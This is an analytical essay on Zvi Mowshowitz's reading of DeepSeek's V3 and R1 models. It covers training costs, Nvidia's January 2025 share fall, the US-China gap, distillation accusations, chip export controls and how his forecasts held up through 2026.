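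Whether DeepSeek had any H100s is still in dispute. In June 2025 US officials told Reuters that it had obtained "large volumes" of them after the ban, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. In September DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, an older chip, and had used them in early experiments with a smaller model. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the restrictions, so the admission is less damaging than it sounds.

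The size of DeepSeek's chip stock is weak evidence of what V3 cost to train. A company with 50,000 chips can still train a model on 2,048 of them, and an H100 does calculations no faster than an H800.

### Was V3 cheaper than expected?

Amodei compared V3's $5.6 million with the cost of training a single American model, while many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending in total. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Mowshowitz noted that this agreed with an earlier outside estimate by researcher Aran Komatsuzaki.

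Amodei then argued that V3's cost was roughly what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so by December an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by enough that matching it should take about half the computing. With the fourfold figure, the two factors multiply to eight, so if Sonnet cost $40 million, a model like V3 should have cost about $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek reported.

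Mowshowitz was largely inclined to agree. But the answer depends heavily on the two guesses, and both came from the head of a competing company. In 2020 Amodei's team published a much slower rate of 1.68-fold a year, which covered only improvements in algorithms. At that rate the expected saving would be about 3.4-fold, and a model like V3 should have cost $12 million, about twice what DeepSeek reported. Amodei thought progress had sped up a lot since then, and Patel and colleagues also cite a fourfold rate. His figure is therefore reasonable, but it isn't precise enough to show that V3 was merely average.

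V3 matched or beat Llama with an eleventh of the chip-hours. At Amodei's rate of progress, the five months between the two models would explain only a 1.8-fold saving. DeepSeek was therefore far more efficient than Meta, even if it was no more efficient than Anthropic. This fits Mowshowitz's remark that Meta's AI team was the one group that really should panic.

Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and found R1 much less interesting as engineering. He praised DeepSeek for pushing the mixture-of-experts method further than before and reducing the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he repeated that V3 contained important innovations but was on the same curve of falling costs as earlier models.

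### The cost of turning V3 into R1

DeepSeek didn't disclose R1's training cost in January. Patel and colleagues suspected that it was hiding how much computing it had used because the figure would reveal that it had more chips than people thought. Mowshowitz had accepted Claude's estimate of $2 million to $3 million.

The answer came in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The researchers had used 512 H800s for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours:

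(512 × 198) + (512 × 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

At $2 an hour this comes to about $294,000, so Claude's estimate was seven to ten times too high. Mowshowitz had called the extra step a substantial part of V3's headline cost, but it was about 5%. Amodei's guess, "probably very cheap", was more accurate. Correcting the mistake strengthens Mowshowitz's case that "v3 implies r1", because the step between them was even cheaper than he thought.

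The figure is also believable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the cost of reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese reasoning model, at $530,000. That training used 512 H800s for three weeks.

Like the V3 figure, $294,000 covers only the runs that DeepSeek counted. It excludes staff costs and, presumably, the trials on A100s and failed methods. It also excludes the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had already spent on V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains. Some headlines nevertheless gave $294,000 as the cost of the whole model, the same kind of misreading as in January.

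### The market fall of 27 January

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The company lost more than $500 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in history. The shares rose 8.8% on Tuesday, recovering a little over two-fifths of the fall.

Mowshowitz thought Nvidia's share price should have risen rather than fallen. He disclosed on the Monday that he already owned Nvidia shares and had bought more that day, so he had a financial interest in this argument. Amodei also called the fall "baffling".

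Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could train a good model with so few chips, companies would buy fewer of them. The usual reply was the Jevons paradox, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked that day. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using for more things. The same can happen with AI, but only if demand rises enough. If each task needs a tenth as much computing, total computing doubles when people run twenty times as many tasks, but halves when they run only five times as many.

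Mowshowitz expected efficiency gains to increase demand for chips. He thought that running reasoning models would take a great many chips, and that a company that adopted DeepSeek's methods could train a better model with the chips it already planned to buy. Amodei made the same point about training, arguing that companies put every saving into smarter models because those models are worth so much. Mowshowitz acknowledged that demand would fall if AI were close to a limit and had a fixed set of uses, but he thought even R1 was already too useful for that to be true. Patel and colleagues considered the Jevons paradox overhyped but closer to the truth than the panic, and reported that demand for the new models was already pushing up the price of H100s.

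A stronger argument for selling was that Nvidia's profits could shrink even while demand for computing grew. Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investment analyst, argued that competitors could erode Nvidia's advantages. Mowshowitz called this a good argument but rejected Emanuel's further claim that the industry had bought far too much computing power. He had also said that Nvidia could sell every chip it made either way, which implies that extra demand wouldn't quickly raise its sales.

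The timing was also odd, because DeepSeek had published V3 in December and R1 a week before the fall, and only the app's success was new. Ben Thompson suggested that the market was absorbing a short-term shock before the long-term benefits arrived, but Mowshowitz objected that share prices are supposed to reflect the long term already. He attributed most of the fall to a change of mood, made worse by investors who had borrowed to buy Nvidia and had to sell when it dropped. Bitcoin, which DeepSeek had given investors no reason to sell, also fell by more than 5%.

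Others doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall. Roon suggested that traders might expect tighter limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, or fear that a free model would leave some American labs without funding. Late on Monday, after the fall, President Trump threatened tariffs on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Yudkowsky concluded that people with advance knowledge of the threat had sold their shares. Mowshowitz was fairly confident that these sales hadn't caused most of the fall, since Trump had made similar threats before and might be bluffing. Nvidia's price also barely moved when the threat became public, and it rose the next day.

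## What did R1 show about China's position?

Mowshowitz concluded that the United States still led China in AI, though by much less than he had supposed. R1 surprised him less than V3 had, because DeepSeek already had a strong base model and had previewed R1 in November, so a finished reasoning model was the natural next step. Dean Ball, a policy writer, had bet that a Chinese company would reproduce o1 within three months of its release. Mowshowitz gave Ball credit for the bet and agreed that such a model was inevitable, but he didn't think anyone should have expected one as good as R1 so soon.

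### How far behind was DeepSeek?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that China had "roughly caught up" and that any strategy relying on a lasting American lead was fragile. Mowshowitz agreed that such a strategy was fragile, since a lead could always disappear. He disagreed that China had roughly caught up, because R1 was a little worse than o1 and OpenAI was about to release o3.

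He also disagreed with people who thought almost anyone could now do what DeepSeek had done. The software writer Patrick McKenzie reasoned that if a leading model takes about 100 engineers and tens of millions of dollars, ten thousand companies could plan one. Mowshowitz replied that they would need the right engineers, since Meta had hired far more people and spent far more money, with worse results. He thought that if ten thousand companies did write such a plan, at least 9,900 of them shouldn't try it.

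Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, argued that when a newcomer's first big product is this good, the next one tends to be a shock, as with the first iPhone or early SpaceX. Mowshowitz answered that most of Wong's examples had beaten complacent rivals with a new idea, whereas DeepSeek was following rivals that were investing as hard as they could. He thought DeepSeek probably didn't belong on Wong's list. Wong also thought people were overreacting because the company was Chinese. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, he wrote that if a lab in the American Midwest had found the same savings, everyone would simply have copied them.

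Amodei estimated that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, based on training dates rather than release dates. That matters because DeepSeek published its models almost as soon as they worked, while American companies spent longer on testing. Mowshowitz argued in June 2025 that these quick releases had made DeepSeek look closer to the American companies than it was.

Later estimates are similar. The forecaster Peter Wildeford compared R1-0528, the May 2025 update, with the best American scores on three tests and found it about four months behind in mathematics, five in science and eleven in software engineering. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and wrote in its technical report that the model was three to six months behind the leaders. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports that figure but adds that the gap "feels further". Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations'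 *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), put the American lead at about seven months.

| DeepSeek model | Estimate by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | Amodei | 7–10 |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | Wildeford | 4–11, depending on the test |
| V4 (April 2026) | DeepSeek | 3–6 |
| V4 (April 2026) | McGuire | About 7 |

These people measured different things, and two of them work for competing AI companies. Still, there is little sign in their numbers that DeepSeek was either closing the gap or falling years behind. By late 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind them. If progress speeds up, though, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same. McGuire thought this might already be happening, because American companies were using AI to develop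 their next models.

### Why following is easier than leading

Mowshowitz was calm mainly because DeepSeek had built on what others had discovered. OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason would work, and Hendrycks thought enough of the method had leaked for others to figure out the rest. A ChinaTalk article, which Mowshowitz quoted as roughly right, claimed that a chaser needs only a tenth of a pioneer's computing power.

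A follower saves money largely by skipping the leader's failures. If the leader spends $100 million on ten ideas and one works, a follower that knows which one can get the same result for $10 million. But to move ahead, the follower has to pay for failed ideas too. Matching the leader is therefore weak evidence that a company can overtake it.

Amodei had a second reason to think R1's near-parity wouldn't last. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was spending little on it, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. A company with relatively few chips could keep up at that stage, but not once its rivals were spending hundreds of millions. Aidan McLaughlin compared the moment to a sharp bend on a racetrack, where all the cars brake and briefly look level.

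But the same argument also supports Hendrycks. If followers can copy each advance within months at a fraction of the cost, then good ideas give America only a short lead, and a lasting lead has to come from something harder to copy, which for Mowshowitz was chips. He also suggested that a company that no longer wanted competitors to copy its discoveries could keep its best models for internal use.

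### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which its terms of service forbid. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the evidence was substantial. The investor Vinod Khosla reported that R1 made the same mistakes as o1.

Mowshowitz found the complaint funny because OpenAI had itself trained on other people's work. He thought DeepSeek had probably broken the terms of service, but that this was almost certainly not theft in the sense its accusers meant. Similar models trained by similar methods will make similar mistakes, and DeepSeek had explained how it trained R1. He was surest about V3, which he said was definitely not a distillation. It's also hard to see how DeepSeek could have copied o1's reasoning wholesale, since OpenAI hid it.

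By June 2025 Mowshowitz was less sure. The user Gallabytes noticed that DeepSeek's model had switched from sounding like OpenAI's GPT-4o to sounding like Google's Gemini, whose reasoning had been visible. Even Teortaxes, who usually defended DeepSeek, thought the distillation claim was sound. Mowshowitz was inclined to believe Teortaxes and now called DeepSeek's denial questionable.

Mowshowitz didn't think that learning from rivals' outputs made R1 any less capable, but it did change what R1 showed about DeepSeek, because a company can't use that method to pass its rivals. He suggested that DeepSeek might be releasing models comparable to its rivals' models from four to eight months earlier, while being more than twelve months behind in its ability to advance the field.

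The evidence published since then mostly concerns later models. V3's training data did include some answers from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek could have collected them unintentionally along with other web pages. In 2026 the accusations became much more specific. Michael Horowitz, another contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations article, writes that DeepSeek used over 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges to extract Claude's abilities. But Anthropic gave those figures as combined totals for three Chinese companies, and attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek.

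That smaller number could still matter, since Alex Dimakis had needed only 17,000 examples to train a good reasoning model. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese ones, of extracting abilities from American models on a large scale. None of this shows that DeepSeek distilled o1 to make R1, so Mowshowitz's answer to the original charge still holds. His later suspicion about DeepSeek's methods looks better founded, although the companies making the accusations compete with DeepSeek.

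### The dispute over chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Critics thought R1 showed that the policy had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the restrictions may even have helped China, because engineers who couldn't get enough chips had to learn to use them efficiently. Chinese companies could also buy chips on the black market or use computers in other countries. Once China made its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

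Mowshowitz replied that DeepSeek was short of chips and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said so in November 2024. Liang stood to benefit if the controls were lifted, but DeepSeek's behaviour supported his claim. When the company suddenly became famous, it asked for support in building computing capacity in China.

DeepSeek's efficiency also did not make up for having fewer chips, because American companies could adopt the same methods. If a new method doubles what every chip can do, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times the capacity.

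The controls had also barely begun to work. The first version had let Nvidia sell China the H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told Congress that officials had realised by December 2022 that the rules wouldn't work as intended, but the government didn't block the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in those twelve months exceeded $9 billion. Mowshowitz expected the restrictions to hurt more as American companies moved to newer chips that DeepSeek couldn't legally buy.

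Amodei also wanted strong controls, but his reasoning partly conflicted with this. He wrote that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies, and that the controls weren't the main reason for its innovations. It had perhaps a half or a third as many chips as the largest American companies, which was plenty for a model like V3. He expected the controls to matter when AI needed millions of chips, arguing that a smuggler might hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion.

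V4 is a good test of these arguments. Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) concludes that scarcity both drove DeepSeek to innovate and limited how far it could go, which partly supports each side. DeepSeek designed V4 to get more out of limited computing power. But it lacked the chips to offer the larger version, V4 Pro, to most customers, and it had put off work on image generation partly for the same reason.

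The controls were only one cause of DeepSeek's difficulties. According to a Chinese news report translated by ChinaTalk, V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting to the new chips. Other Chinese companies avoided some of this trouble by using Nvidia chips smuggled into China or located abroad, but DeepSeek was under more pressure to prove that Chinese chips were good enough.

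DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. American officials said these included smuggled Blackwells, the generation after Hopper, while ChinaTalk describes the company as limited to old Hoppers. V4's technical report doesn't name the chips, so it remains unclear which account is right.

Huawei has made more progress with chips for running models than for training them. In April 2026 it confirmed that its Ascend systems would be able to run V4, and DeepSeek expected to cut V4 Pro's price sharply once Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume later that year. The Brookings argument was partly right, since the shortage gave DeepSeek a strong reason to make Chinese chips usable. But Huawei planned to ship only 750,000 of one version of the Ascend 950 in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates to one week of American production, adjusted for quality.

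### The two mistakes he feared

Mowshowitz warned on 29 January of "two equal and opposite deadly mistakes". One was to give up America's advantage in chips by lifting export controls, and perhaps to publish its best models too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, for example, wanted to let China buy chips meant for running models. Mowshowitz objected that companies could use many of the same chips for training, and that reasoning models needed a lot of computing power to run anyway.

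The other mistake was to race China to build AI smarter than people without any plan for keeping control of it. He compared the mood to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. He feared that a frightened government would treat all safety work as an unacceptable delay, or even press companies to stop doing it. He thought this would be self-defeating, because nobody could sensibly trust an AI with the most valuable work until they had made it safe.

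This was why Amodei's essay bothered Mowshowitz so much. Amodei expected AI smarter than nearly all humans at nearly everything by 2026 or 2027. If China got millions of chips, he thought, the US and China would both have such systems, and China might take the lead by focusing more on military uses. If China didn't get the chips, America and its allies could use their AI to build still better AI and perhaps turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

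Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls. But he read the rest of Amodei's essay as a call to rush into AI that improves itself, the process he thought people were least ready to control. He found this "deeply disappointing" from the head of a company founded to make AI safe. Nathan Labenz, who hosts an AI podcast, counted 24 uses of the word "control" in the essay, all about exports. Amodei did not mention safety or alignment (making an AI pursue the goals people intend) anywhere in the essay.

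In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one commenter questioned whether such a lead would last, arguing that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. The commenter acknowledged that China might then lack the chips to run enough copies. That possibility supports Amodei's case for export controls, but it also means the lead would depend on chips and security as much as on who built the model first.

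Mowshowitz wanted America to "Pick Up the Phone" and talk with China. Neither country would benefit from an AI that nobody could control, and DeepSeek's signature on a Chinese safety commitment suggested to him that agreements were possible. He also wanted America to attract China's best engineers through immigration, which would strengthen its position without encouraging a race. He admitted that talks weren't very likely. He also accepted that racing could be reasonable if DeepSeek was close to human-level AI, intended to publish it, and neither Beijing nor a deal would stop it, so his case against a race depended a good deal on what the Chinese government wanted.

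### What Beijing knew

Mowshowitz guessed that the Chinese government hadn't understood what DeepSeek was releasing and was "asleep at the wheel". DeepSeek said it wanted to build AI as capable as people and give it to everyone. He thought the Communist Party would dislike this once it noticed, because it can't control or censor a model that people run on their own computers.

The guess had some support. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told the *Washington Post* that many other start-ups had received more government money and contracts, and DeepSeek had largely taken the government by surprise. When a critic pointed out that Beijing had plainly allowed the release, Mowshowitz answered that the government had realised too late and was now embracing a national champion. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because official support after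 the release fits it as well as official anger would have.

Mowshowitz expected official attention to bring conditions, and it did. According to McGuire, DeepSeek reportedly adapted V4 to Huawei's chips at Beijing's direction. But as of April 2026, when V4 came out under a licence as permissive as R1's, the government had not stopped DeepSeek from publishing its weights. ChinaTalk notes that other Chinese laboratories had begun to keep their models private, and attributes this to a lack of money. Mowshowitz had also suspected that DeepSeek's openness might be temporary, because Liang had said only that a strong technical community had to come *first*. In August 2026 DeepSeek offered a new version of V4 Pro through its paid service, and Willison couldn't confirm whether the weights would follow.

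### How his forecasts turned out

Mowshowitz expected DeepSeek to release V4 and R2 during 2025, and thought they would easily beat V3, R1 and probably every other model then available. DeepSeek released neither that year, and V4 arrived in April 2026.

However, DeepSeek did make better models in 2025. R1-0528 raised R1's score on OTIS Mock AIME from 53% to 66% in Epoch AI's tests. In November, DeepSeekMath-V2 matched the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that OpenAI and Google had reached earlier in the year, as Willison reported. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December. Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* judged it equal to the best American models in several areas, but Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow*, thought it did worse in practice than on benchmarks and wasn't at the frontier. Even on his less favorable view, DeepSeek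 had made much of the progress he predicted, though in models with other names.

In June 2025 he had added that a long wait for R2 would show how much the chip shortage was holding DeepSeek back. V4's delay partly supports this, though the move to Huawei's chips makes it hard to separate the effect of the shortage from that of the pressure to use Chinese hardware. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought V4 was probably the largest open-weights model yet, at 1.6 trillion parameters. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) called its benchmark results competitive but not the best.

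Mowshowitz was right that American companies would soon move further ahead. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, eleven days after R1. In June he wrote that America's lead had been very clear within two weeks. The full o3 arrived in mid-April, which was later than the month or two he had predicted. It comfortably beat even the updated R1 on OTIS Mock AIME.

Mowshowitz's forecast that American companies would keep spending heavily on chips clearly came true. In April 2026, ChinaTalk reported that Western companies were increasingly training and running their models on Blackwell chips, and that the investor Masayoshi Son had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI alone.

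His predictions about export controls were less accurate. He had been confident that Trump wouldn't respond to R1 by selling China more chips. He also expected Trump to keep a rule from Biden's last days in office that limited chip exports to most of the world. Trump's government scrapped that rule in May 2025. It had restricted the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, in April, but agreed in July to allow sales again. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful Hopper chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The ban on Blackwell chips was still in force in April 2026, but the controls as a whole were weaker than he had expected.
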